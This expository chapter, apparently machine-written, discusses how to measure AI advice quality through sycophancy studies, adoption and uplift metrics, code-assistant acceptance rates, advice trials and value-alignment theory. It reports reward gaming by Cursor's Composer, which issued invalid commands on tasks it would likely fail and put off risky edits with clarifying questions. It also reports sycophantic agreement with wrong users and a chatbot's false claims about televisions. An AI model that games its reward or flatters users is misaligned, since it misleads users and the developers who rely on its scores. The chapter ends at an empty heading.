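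Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had a language model write marking criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, once with criteria that emphasised the value and once with criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite, and it was higher in the first case for all 20 values.

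The researchers had selected these values because they expected them to encourage agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant instruction can reward sycophancy, but not that most do. A developer who tells an automated judge to reward "supportive" study advice should at least check how it scores advice to a student who is wrong about how to revise.

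Agreement can also increase after training has ended. When the team gave 14 existing models a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, and 14% of the time with those who seemed open to it. Models that give recommendations may therefore be less likely to correct users who seem unwilling to be corrected.

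These findings are easier to reconcile than the title *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests. Yang and colleagues measured how sycophantic models are at each stage of training, and found that most of the sycophancy is there before training on preferences. Shapira and colleagues' formula gives the change during preference training, which depends on p(1 − p), where p is how often the model already agrees with false beliefs. That term is zero for a model that never agrees with them and largest for one that does so half the time. Better example answers would leave less agreement for later training to amplify, but satisfaction would still not be safe to optimise, because a chatbot can please people in other ways, as Meta's did when it learned to say goodbye. None of the three models that Yang and colleagues studied is known to have been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own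 users, which OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training.

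## Adoption and what it shows about a recommendation

A developer who distrusts what users say about advice can look at what they do with it. A log of behaviour would show, for example, if a user gave a revision plan a thumbs-up but never opened it. But people act on advice in stages, and counting those who acted doesn't show whether they did so because of the advice or whether it helped them.

### From accepting to endorsing

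A student accepts a recommendation to test herself when she tells the chatbot she will, or presses a button that adds the sessions to her calendar. She carries it out when she starts the first session. She keeps the routine if she is still following it three weeks later, and repeats it if she returns to it for her next exam without a reminder. Months later she may also endorse it, meaning that she would choose it again. Her endorsement amounts to a rating made in hindsight, after trying the advice.

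The same recommendations can rank in opposite orders at two stages of adoption. Suppose 90% of students accept plan A but only a tenth of them still follow it after three weeks, while 40% accept plan B and half of them still follow it. At that point, 9% of all students are following plan A and 20% are following plan B. A company that records only acceptances would still promote plan A.

Figures from the later stages have a different fault, because the people who remain are mostly those the advice suited. If 40 students start self-testing, 15 keep it up and 14 of those are glad they did, then 93% of current users endorse the method. If none of the students who gave up are glad they tried it, only 35% of all those who tried the method endorse it.

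People also do things they don't endorse, such as playing a game every night that they wish they had never installed. And some advice has no later stages to measure. A person accepts a job offer once but can keep following a study routine, so the right stage to measure differs between the two. When someone follows good advice not to buy a laptop, the shop's log doesn't record it.

### Uplift

Many people who follow a recommendation would have done the same thing without it. Uplift leaves them out:

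uplift = P(user does it, if the model recommends it) − P(user does it, if the model does not)

Suppose a model reminds people to check the spelling of an essay before handing it in, and 90% of them do. If 88% would have done so anyway, the uplift is 2 percentage points. When the model suggests reading the essay aloud instead, 40% do, but 10% would have done so anyway, so the uplift is 30 points. A developer who optimises for adoption will choose the spelling tip, even though the other tip changes what far more people do.

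Nobody can observe uplift for a single user, since she either got the recommendation or didn't. The developer has to withhold it from a random group and compare that group with users who got it. An 80% chance of detecting the spelling tip's 2-point uplift requires about 3,800 users in each group, while the other tip requires only about 30 in each.

The same method can produce a training reward. If the developer withholds the recommendation from a random half of users, it can give each adopter who received it a score of 2, each adopter who didn't a score of −2, and everyone else 0. The average score then equals the uplift. For the spelling tip that average is only 0.02, but each adopter scores 2 or −2, so the reward is extremely noisy.

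A model rewarded for adoption can earn the reward just by guessing what the user was about to do, whereas one rewarded for uplift has to change what she does. People want that from an adviser, but false claims and pressure change behaviour too, so rewarding uplift makes manipulation a more serious problem. Persuading 30 people in 100 to read their essays aloud earns the same reward as persuading 30 in 100 to buy insurance they don't need. To find the average benefit of a recommendation, the developer has to multiply the uplift by the average gain for the people whose behaviour it changed. The revision table omits this step, on the assumption that no adopter would have used the method anyway.

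### The acceptance rate of a code assistant

Code assistants can record adoption in unusual detail because they make suggestions in the editor where programmers then accept, change or delete them. GitHub Copilot, for example, proposes the next lines of code as a programmer types. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared Copilot's usage data with how productive programmers said they were. The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown that programmers accepted, was more closely related to reported productivity than were measures of how much accepted code stayed in the program.

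The result surprised the researchers, but they offer a plausible explanation. They compare a suggestion to a turn in a conversation, which can help even if the programmer soon rewrites the code. Measuring adoption at a later stage is therefore not necessarily better. Still, the study judged both measures against the programmers' own reports, and someone who accepts many suggestions may feel productive for that very reason, whether or not she finishes sooner.

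A developer can raise an acceptance rate without improving a single suggestion. Suppose an assistant shows 100 suggestions and programmers accept 30. The developer then hides the 50 weakest, of which programmers had accepted only 5. Programmers now accept 25 of the 50 they see, so the rate rises from 30% to 50% even though they accept fewer suggestions.

Hiding the weak suggestions may still have been right, since it spares programmers 45 interruptions but loses five suggestions they would have used. That depends on how much an unwanted suggestion hinders programmers compared with how much a wanted one helps them, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure this.

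Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a reward that puts a price on interruptions. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

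0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

With these numbers, one acceptance makes up for three rejections, so the model gets the most reward by hiding any suggestion with less than a 25% chance of acceptance. In the example of 100 suggestions, hiding the weakest 50 raises the total reward from 5 to 12.5, because it removes five acceptances worth 3.75 in total and 45 rejections that would have subtracted 11.25.

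Copilot had used a separate filter for the same purpose. According to Jain, Parth Thakkar examined Copilot's software in 2022 and found that it calculated a score from 11 features and hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. If the score was a probability of acceptance, as Jain's team guesses, Copilot would show a suggestion even when rejection was almost six times as likely as acceptance. The two thresholds reflect different views of how bad it is to interrupt the user, and neither can be derived from the acceptance data.

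Cursor trained its model by releasing new versions to users several times a day, and it took 1.5 to 2 hours after each release to get the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of work programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions than before. Nearly all of the improvement came from showing them fewer suggestions that they would have rejected. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejections fell by about 30%. That could be a considerable relief to someone trying to concentrate, but it doesn't mean that programmers got 28% more useful code. Jain gives no figures on whether the accepted code worked or lasted.

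### Waiting to see whether the code stays

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours, after checking it on a set of tests. In an A/B test, the share of edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, and the share of users who sent a dissatisfied follow-up message fell by 3.13%.

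Getting users to keep a suggestion is harder than getting them to accept it with a key press, but Composer still learned to avoid bad scores. The training system at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if the team hadn't noticed and changed the reward. This resembles hiding the 50 weakest suggestions, except that the model discovered the method itself. Scoring a model only on the recommendations it makes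 gives it an incentive to make fewer.

Jackson and colleagues argue that users trying to get work done are harder to cheat than a simulated test, so each trick serves as a bug report. This is convincing for tricks that annoy somebody or show up in the company's monitoring, as the drop in editing did, but less so for code that stays in place because nobody read it. Most users respond within an hour of an edit, which is long enough to reveal a crash but usually too short to reveal a poor design. The team also writes that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must by definition produce a better model. That is true, but it is in doubt whether the reward does capture this.

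### Adopting part of a suggestion

An acceptance log records adoption as a yes or a no, but people often use only part of what a model proposes. Schön, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions*, studied refactoring, which means improving a program's internal structure without changing what it does. They compared 440 files with the ChatGPT suggestions the developers had worked from. The files came from 169 saved sets of changes whose descriptions linked to the ChatGPT conversation.

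They measured similarity in several ways. The normalised Levenshtein score counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and adjusts for length. The token match rate is the share of the words and symbols in the finished file that also appear in the suggestion. If someone keeps 600 characters of a 2,000-character suggestion, deletes the rest and adds nothing, the Levenshtein similarity is about 0.3 but the token match rate is 100%.

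The Levenshtein scores clustered between 0.1 and 0.3 and above 0.9, which suggests that developers either adopted suggestions almost unchanged or altered them heavily. But the token match rates were nearly all high, so when developers altered a suggestion heavily, they mostly kept the useful part and deleted the rest. The same programmer can therefore appear to have rejected most of the advice or followed all of it, depending on the measure.

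Schön and colleagues also read a subset of the cases. Developers tended to adopt renamed variables, reorganised files and better documentation unchanged. They more often had to repair suggestions that split up complex logic or introduced a new design, because ChatGPT had added unwanted behaviour or lacked access to the rest of the project. One developer spent 16 prompts on a redesign before refusing to go on because it was "ridiculous". In other cases, developers copied the layout of a suggestion but wrote the contents themselves. They had adopted the suggested way of organising code, even though their files looked very unlike the suggestion.

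The study is weak evidence of how often people follow such advice. Developers link to a conversation when they have used something from it, so the data contain no suggestions that they rejected outright. One project supplied 407 of the 440 files. Much of the unmodified adoption was automatic. In one project, a script sent ChatGPT a request, extracted the code and saved it without anybody deciding to accept it. The conversations date from July and August 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Automatic adoption has probably become more important since then, because assistants like Composer edit files themselves. In such cases, a high adoption rate may reflect only how the tool works.

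### A trial of personal advice

Researchers can check records to see whether programmers used suggested code, but they usually have to ask people whether they followed advice about their lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked them in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as their topic, answered some questions about it, and had a 20-minute conversation with one of nine versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random.

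Eight versions gave advice on the chosen topic, one for each combination of three settings: whether the instructions to the model stressed safety, whether they called for concrete or general advice, and whether the model had access to the participant's personal details and answers. In the ninth version, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

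Of those who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% in the control group. The hobby chatbot had no instruction to give advice but still offered about 0.4 pieces per exchange.

The control figure makes 75.6% much less striking, though it is hard to say exactly what it means. Advice about a hobby may be easy and pleasant to follow, or may match what the person was going to do. Participants may also have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it, or because they only vaguely remembered the conversation. If a share s of people say yes regardless, and a share f of the others really followed the advice, then

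share who report following = s + (1 − s)f

With s at 40%, the real rates would be 59% for personal advice and 33% for hobbies, a gap of 27 points instead of the reported 16. So if a tendency to say yes is equally common in both groups, it inflates both figures but narrows the gap. If people who had discussed a serious problem felt more obliged to say yes, the reported gap could instead be too wide. Luettgau and colleagues had no record of behaviour that could show whether this happened.

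The 16-point gap also doesn't measure how much the advice changed what people did, because the two groups received different advice. If the chatbot told someone who slept badly to leave her phone in the kitchen, she might have done so anyway. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers would have to ask people who had the same problem but didn't get the advice whether they had moved their phones.

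The trial gives a cleaner estimate for personalisation, because all the participants in that comparison had discussed a personal problem. When the model could see their details, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it couldn't. Participants were also more likely to report following advice that had surprised them. This is only a correlation, but it is weak evidence that the advice influenced them, because people rarely plan to do something that surprises them. In an exploratory analysis, flattery in the conversation was also associated with following advice, although the overall measure of sycophancy was not.

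People did not appear to be more careful when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and found no clear relationship between these ratings and how often people followed the advice. Even for very severe problems, 62% reported following it. A developer therefore cannot assume that users will screen out bad recommendations when the stakes are high.

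The high adoption brought no lasting advantage in well-being. The well-being score combined ten questionnaires on mood, health, sleep and social life. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem were 0.09 points worse off than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. About 6 to 8% of participants crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or got noticeably worse, at much the same rate in every version.

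A company that compared adopters with non-adopters would have reached a more favourable conclusion. At the follow-up, people who said they had followed personal advice had gained 0.11 points more in well-being than those who said they hadn't. But among people who had talked about hobbies, the corresponding difference was 0.17 points. People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is.

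These results don't show that the advice was useless. If following either kind of advice raised well-being by 0.11 points, the advice groups would be only 0.02 points ahead because they followed advice more often, and the trial was too small to detect that difference. A conversation about hobbies may also do some good in itself, and the trial had no group that talked to nobody. Each participant had one conversation with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, behind a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a developer can't infer a benefit from three quarters of users saying they followed the advice.

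### Pension savers who move part of the way

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, recorded choices directly instead of relying on self-report. They asked 400 employees in South Korea who invested their own workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw one of two recommended portfolios and could revise their first choice. Both portfolios were based on the same product information, but GPT-4 Turbo's was fairly aggressive and GPT-4o's was more conservative. Participants knew only that an AI had made the recommendation, and they could earn a bonus based on their portfolio's performance.

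To measure influence, the researchers drew a line from the conservative portfolio, at 0, to the aggressive one, at 1, and located each participant's final choice along it. They then calculated

pass-through = average final position of those shown the aggressive portfolio − average final position of those shown the conservative one

The pass-through would be 0 if everyone ignored the advice and 1 if everyone copied it exactly. It was about 0.37. Each person saw a randomly assigned portfolio, so the recommendation must have caused the difference.

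Of the participants, 81% revised their choice, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half of the suggested change. The 81% is not an uplift, because everybody received advice and some would have changed their minds anyway if given a second chance. The pass-through avoids this problem because the subtraction cancels out anything people would have done regardless of the recommendation. So a developer who can't reasonably withhold advice from students can still measure its influence by recommending revision methods at random.

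The advice changed how much risk people took but didn't make their investments detectably more efficient. Participants who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with higher expected returns and higher volatility, but the groups' Sharpe ratios (the expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility) didn't detectably differ. Adding a short explanation of the reasoning behind the portfolio didn't detectably change how closely people followed it. This offers some reassurance that persuasive wording has little effect, but a fixed paragraph is a weak test of how persuasive a chatbot could be in conversation.

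Participants made a single choice on a screen, with no real savings at stake, so the experiment measured whether they accepted a recommendation but not whether they carried it out or kept to it. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that users adopt much of whatever recommendation they are shown. Whether a saver should take more risk depends on her circumstances and on how much a bad year would worry her, and the two fixed portfolios did not reflect either.

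### What a choice reveals

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach they call revealed preference. If a person could have had either of two things and took one, she has shown that she prefers it. Her choice is better evidence than her saying she likes something, because she has to live with the consequences of choosing. So if users take up more of one model's recommendations than another's, that model must more often be recommending what they want. A developer can therefore serve users by raising adoption, without having to decide what is good for them.

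This argument works only if people know what they are choosing. The customers who bought televisions because a chatbot falsely claimed they had 8K resolution showed that they wanted 8K, not those televisions. The argument also works only if the preference existed before the recommendation. In the pension experiment, similar groups of people chose different amounts of risk because of a random draw, so their final portfolios can't have reflected only how much risk they already wanted.

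Even a well-informed person with settled preferences may act against them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though she hopes somebody will take it away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad.

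Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item she looks at tempts the impulsive self with probability p, in which case she goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Items are worth v to it on average while it wants more, and nothing afterwards. Each item also takes time that would be worth W to her elsewhere.

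The reflective self expects to enjoy 1/(1 − q) items before it has had enough. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. If she visits at all, this gives

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and stays away if the net value would be negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

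| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| As tempting as she will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

She views ten items in each of the last two rows, but she gains nothing in one and 10 in the other. A developer who records only the number of items can't tell the two cases apart. If the developer can increase only temptation, engagement is highest when the visit is worth nothing to her. With slightly more temptation she stops coming, so the company sees engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

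Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company sincerely wants to benefit its users. The harm comes from reading behaviour as preference, so good intentions wouldn't prevent it. In their model, some temptation makes the user better off if more tempting items are also more valuable. If v rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, her net value rises from 5 when p is 0 to a peak of about 6.5 when p is 0.55. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.9, where her net value is again zero.

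The model fits a shopping assistant that ends each answer with another product better than it fits advice about a study routine. A student doesn't test herself on chemistry for a whole term on impulse. Impulses are more likely to stop her from following demanding advice that she wants to follow, in which case adoption understates how much she values it. A developer who looks only at adoption could therefore build an assistant that recommends too many impulse purchases and too few difficult habits.

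Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, a choice they can't justify mathematically. A student who planned four hours of revision and stopped after two because she was exhausted may have judged better when she stopped than when she made the plan.

### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

The two-self model shows that engagement and preference can differ, but not how much they differ in practice. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the difference on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten posts the ranking would have shown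 them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Participants saw these posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

Users preferred the posts the engagement ranking selected, but only very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political posts it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list. In Twitter's own experiments, the ranking had made people spend more time on the site, so a company that judged by behaviour would have considered it a clear success.

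The ranking also selected posts that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side than those in the chronological list. That list contained only posts from accounts users had chosen to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the difference. Users' answers about individual posts also show that they hadn't simply wanted the angrier political material.

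A user's stated preferences can be as one-sided as her clicks. Milli and colleagues took about twenty posts per user and picked the ten that the user had said she most wanted to see. This list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards that side as the engagement ranking did.

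The audit compared only single moments. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they may have tired as they answered the same questions about twenty posts. It is still good evidence that behaviour and stated preference can diverge, and that the divergence depends on the subject. It is weaker evidence about recommendations from a language model, because following advice to change jobs takes far more effort and commitment than lingering over an infuriating post.

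### The case for counting use

Advice helps only if people use it. Suppose a study plan adds 10 exam points for each student who follows it, but recommending it raises the share of students who do so by only 1 percentage point. The recommendation then adds an average of 0.1 points per student advised. Recommending a plan that adds 3 points but raises that share by 20 percentage points adds 0.6. A model trained only to recommend the best method in principle might tell every student to revise for five hours a day. Whatever a developer wants for users, the model has to recommend things that people will do, and adoption is the most direct evidence of that.

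Lasting use is also harder to fake than a rating. Pressing thumbs-up takes a second, whereas two half-hour sessions a week for twelve weeks take 12 hours. Suppose two routines sound equally good and everybody accepts them. One is useless, and 30% of its remaining users give up each week as they notice this. The other is useful and loses 5% a week. After one week, the useless routine still has 70% of its users and the useful one has 95%. After ten weeks, the figures are 3% and 60%. Flattery can get more people to accept the useless routine, but it would have to work again every week to keep them going.

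This protection depends on users noticing that a routine doesn't work. Rereading feels effective, so students may stick with it as long as they would with a method that helps them more. It also depends on users being free to stop. A team may keep a bad code design for years because replacing it would mean rewriting the program, or because everyone else at the company has adopted it. Savers often leave a pension where it is because they never get round to moving it. Long use is therefore good evidence of benefit only when people can see the results and can easily stop.

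A developer also needs to know why people stop following a recommendation or using the model. A student who gives up self-testing after one dull evening looks the same in the log as one who stops because she has passed the exam. Someone who asks a chatbot to check her German emails every day until she learns to write them without help would count as a lost user.

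## The user's values as a target

When someone stops asking a chatbot to check her German emails, the developer can't tell whether it served her well without knowing what she wanted. If she hoped to write German without help, losing her as a user was a success, but if she just wanted correct emails, any grammar lessons wasted her time. In value alignment, the target is what she wants on reflection, within limits set by other people's interests.

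The revision table counted exam points as the benefit for every student, but two students in the same class can want different things. Maya wants to master chemistry because she hopes to study it at university. Tom needs a pass so he can drop the subject, and would rather spend his evenings with his band. Suppose that each would score 60 on average without revising, that the pass mark is 50, and that luck gives the marks a standard deviation of 5 points. Tom then passes 97.7% of the time without revising, 98.6% if he uses the checklist, which adds one point, and almost always if he tests himself, which adds eight. If self-testing takes 20 hours, he would give up that time with the band to raise his chance of passing by about 1.4 percentage points over the checklist. A good adviser would recommend the checklist to Tom and self-testing to Maya, even if both typed the same question.

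### Six things a model could align with

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six goals that people often confuse when they talk about AI that does what its user wants. Each goal could lead to different advice if, for example, Maya asks for a plan to reread all her chemistry notes and a friend has offered her a leaked copy of the exam paper.

| The model aligns with | Advice that Maya gets |
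|---|---|
| Instructions | Reread all the notes, including chapters the exam doesn't cover |
| Expressed intentions | Reread the chapters the exam covers |
| Revealed preferences | Use the checklist, as she did before her last three exams |
| Informed preferences | Self-test until one in the morning, using the leaked paper |
| Interests | Self-test using the leaked paper, but stop in time to sleep |
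| Values | Self-test, stop in time to sleep, and leave the leaked paper alone |

Following instructions literally fails because what people ask for can differ from what they want, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. Following Maya's intentions avoids this problem, but her intentions may rest on a mistake, such as the belief that rereading works well.

Revealed preferences are easy to record but hard to interpret, because many motives can explain the same behaviour. Maya may have used checklists because she likes them, because she thinks they work, or because she always starts too late, and each explanation calls for different advice. Her past behaviour also reveals little about choices she has never faced, such as which degree to take.

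Gabriel adds that people want things that harm them, that some of their preferences concern how other people should live, and that preferences adapt to circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. Tom may aim only for a pass because nobody at his school ever suggested he could do better. A brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026) also gives misinformed and adapted preferences as reasons to doubt that satisfying preferences makes people better off.

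Informed preferences are what Maya would want if she were rational and knew the facts. They would not reflect her mistake about rereading, but nobody can observe them, so the developer has to infer them from her actual preferences. This standard also places almost no limits on her ends. David Hume argued that someone can be fully informed and still want almost anything, including harm to themselves or others. Some philosophers reply that a rational person would not have worthless ends, such as giving up friends and health to count blades of grass, but they disagree about which ends are rational.

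The last two rows use standards that don't depend on what Maya wants. Her interests include health, education and relationships. But something can be in her interest even if she isn't entitled to it, like the leaked paper. Gabriel therefore ends with values, which he defines as what the system morally ought to do, according to the individual or society. He favours principles that leave people free to direct the system within moral limits.

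This sense of "values" is wider than the one in which Maya values chemistry. Value alignment for a recommending model starts from something close to informed preferences and adds Gabriel's moral limits. A model optimised only for users' interests might treat the two students alike, because if it promoted education for everybody, it would push Tom towards self-testing too.

### What well-being would have the model maximise

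A developer who wants to promote users' interests needs a view of well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes for them. Philosophical theories of well-being fall into three main families.

According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain ultimately matter. The model would maximise experienced utility, the moment-by-moment sum that Kahneman described, over a whole life instead of a single session. It would recommend self-testing to Tom only if the better mark eventually brought him more enjoyment than 20 hours with his band. It would also tell Maya that she understood chemistry when she didn't, if the belief made her happy and she never found out. Robert Nozick raised the same worry with his thought experiment of an experience machine, which gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel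 as if they were doing them. A hedonist can answer that false beliefs usually lead to disappointment, but this gives the model a reason to tell the truth only when the user is likely to discover it.

Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, whether or not she notices. Maya wants to understand chemistry, so a pleasant illusion of understanding it doesn't count. A model optimised on this view would try to fulfil the user's strongest desires. The usual way to handle mistaken desires is to count only those the user would still have if she were fully informed. Even with this restriction, the model would give Tom the checklist, even if his low ambitions come from his school.

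Objective theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Gabriel's examples include health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He considers this the more widespread kind of account and thinks that people disagree about it less than they do about which ends are rational. A model guided by such a list could encourage Tom to aim higher. But agreeing that education and friendship are both good doesn't determine how many evenings with the band Tom should give up for a better mark. The developer has to choose weights to turn the list into a target, and Tom might reasonably ask how something can be good for him if he doesn't care about it.

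Sen's capability approach reduces that conflict by counting what people are able to do and be. A model that followed it would take into account whether Tom could continue with chemistry if he changed his mind, so it might tell him which courses he couldn't take with a bare pass, then help him with the checklist if he still wanted it.

The theories rarely differ on which film to watch, but they differ more on study, work and relationships, where something unpleasant now may be worthwhile later and people may want too little for themselves.

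### The case against preferences

RLHF treats people's preferences as the thing to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this approach preferentist and argue that it works only for narrow tasks. When people shop for groceries, plan a trip or do maths homework, they will usually trade one consideration against another, so a single score can represent what they want. Choosing a laptop is similar, since most buyers can say roughly how much more they would pay for a lighter one.

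One problem is that a preference records which option someone favours but not why. Suppose Maya and Tom both choose the checklist tonight, Maya because she has a fever and Tom because he only wants to pass. Their choices look identical in the data, but next week the students will need different advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. Maya first evaluates each method by separate standards, such as how well it helps her understand and how tired it leaves her. She then weighs those standards against each other for this occasion, and finally she decides. A reward model trained on choices gets data only about the final decision.

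Some choices also resist a single score. Imagine that Maya has to choose between a chemistry course abroad and one near her ill father, and can't say that either is better. If they were exactly tied, any improvement would settle the matter, because

if u(abroad) = u(home), then u(abroad + £100) > u(home)

If adding £100 to one option leaves her just as undecided, she doesn't value the two equally, and no utility function can represent her attitude to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. A target with gaps can still be coherent, because leaving two options unranked involves no contradiction. But a Bradley-Terry reward model cannot leave them unranked. It would score the two courses about equally, and training could then turn a trivial difference, such as a warmer description of the course abroad, into a firm recommendation.

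Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a model with the standards of a good assistant instead of the user's preferences. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, and it puts her values before her immediate requests. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. They argue that RLHF already works a little like this. Its raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so their choices are evidence about a standard for assistants rather than about what the raters want for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that the training signal is fixed when the company collects the data, while users and the world keep changing.

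This changes what raters should judge, but training still needs a proxy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training models on people's judgements of ideal assistance, among other routes, but a model can learn to sound like a good assistant just as it can learn to sound confident. A model rewarded for recognising hard choices could also avoid bad scores by calling every choice difficult, much as Cursor's Composer avoided them by asking users to clarify their requests. It could then fail to answer questions that it usually should, such as a student's question about whether to reread or self-test.

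Another difficulty is deciding who sets the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them. *Position* (2026), whose full title urges aligning AI to "our aspirations, not our flaws", objects that people with harmful values would bring them to the negotiation, which could end up endorsing them. It proposes objective minimum standards that no agreement may override. Somebody still has to choose those minimum standards, so the same disagreement arises, although people may find it easier to agree on a few prohibitions than on a complete account of good advice.

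### Thick models of value

Developers who distrust preference data often write principles in ordinary language, such as "be helpful". *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such principles are too loose. In its example, a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could help her pass by giving the answers, help her learn by refusing, or explain the ideas without answering the questions. The principle doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity, so the model relies on patterns in its training data, and its responses may vary from case to case.

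One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which represent the reasons behind a person's choices and how their values fit together. The term comes from philosophy, where a thick concept such as "honest" both describes and evaluates something, while a thin one such as "better" only evaluates it. The model's designers would specify what form a value must take but leave its content to the user. They could then try to separate lasting values from fads, addictions and social pressure, which all look the same in a record of choices.

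*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the most developed example. It defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. If Maya wants a good mark only for a university place, "get a good mark" is not one of her values under this definition, but "notice when two ideas explain each other" might be. With this information, a model could recommend that she test herself with questions about why a reaction happens, and it could apply the same value when she later asked how to learn statistics.

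Klingefjord and colleagues collected values by having a language model interview people about difficult cases, including how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with instructions, such as telling her not to do it because of the Bible. After reflecting on what they would pay attention to, they named considerations such as opportunities to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" and used it to look for the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't among those judged wisest.

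That is encouraging evidence that people accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure would give them better advice. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They leave open whether values collected this way can reliably guide a model, and how to tell whether a model is helping someone think or manipulating them.

The required form may also be less neutral than it looks. A believer who says "follow the Bible" may be stating her deepest commitment rather than repeating a slogan. Recording "consult trusted mentors" instead keeps the part that secular people can share but drops the authority she gives to scripture. The recorded values are also still text, so a model has to interpret "trusted mentors" much as it has to interpret "be helpful", although the longer description leaves less room for error.

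### Why values are hard to measure

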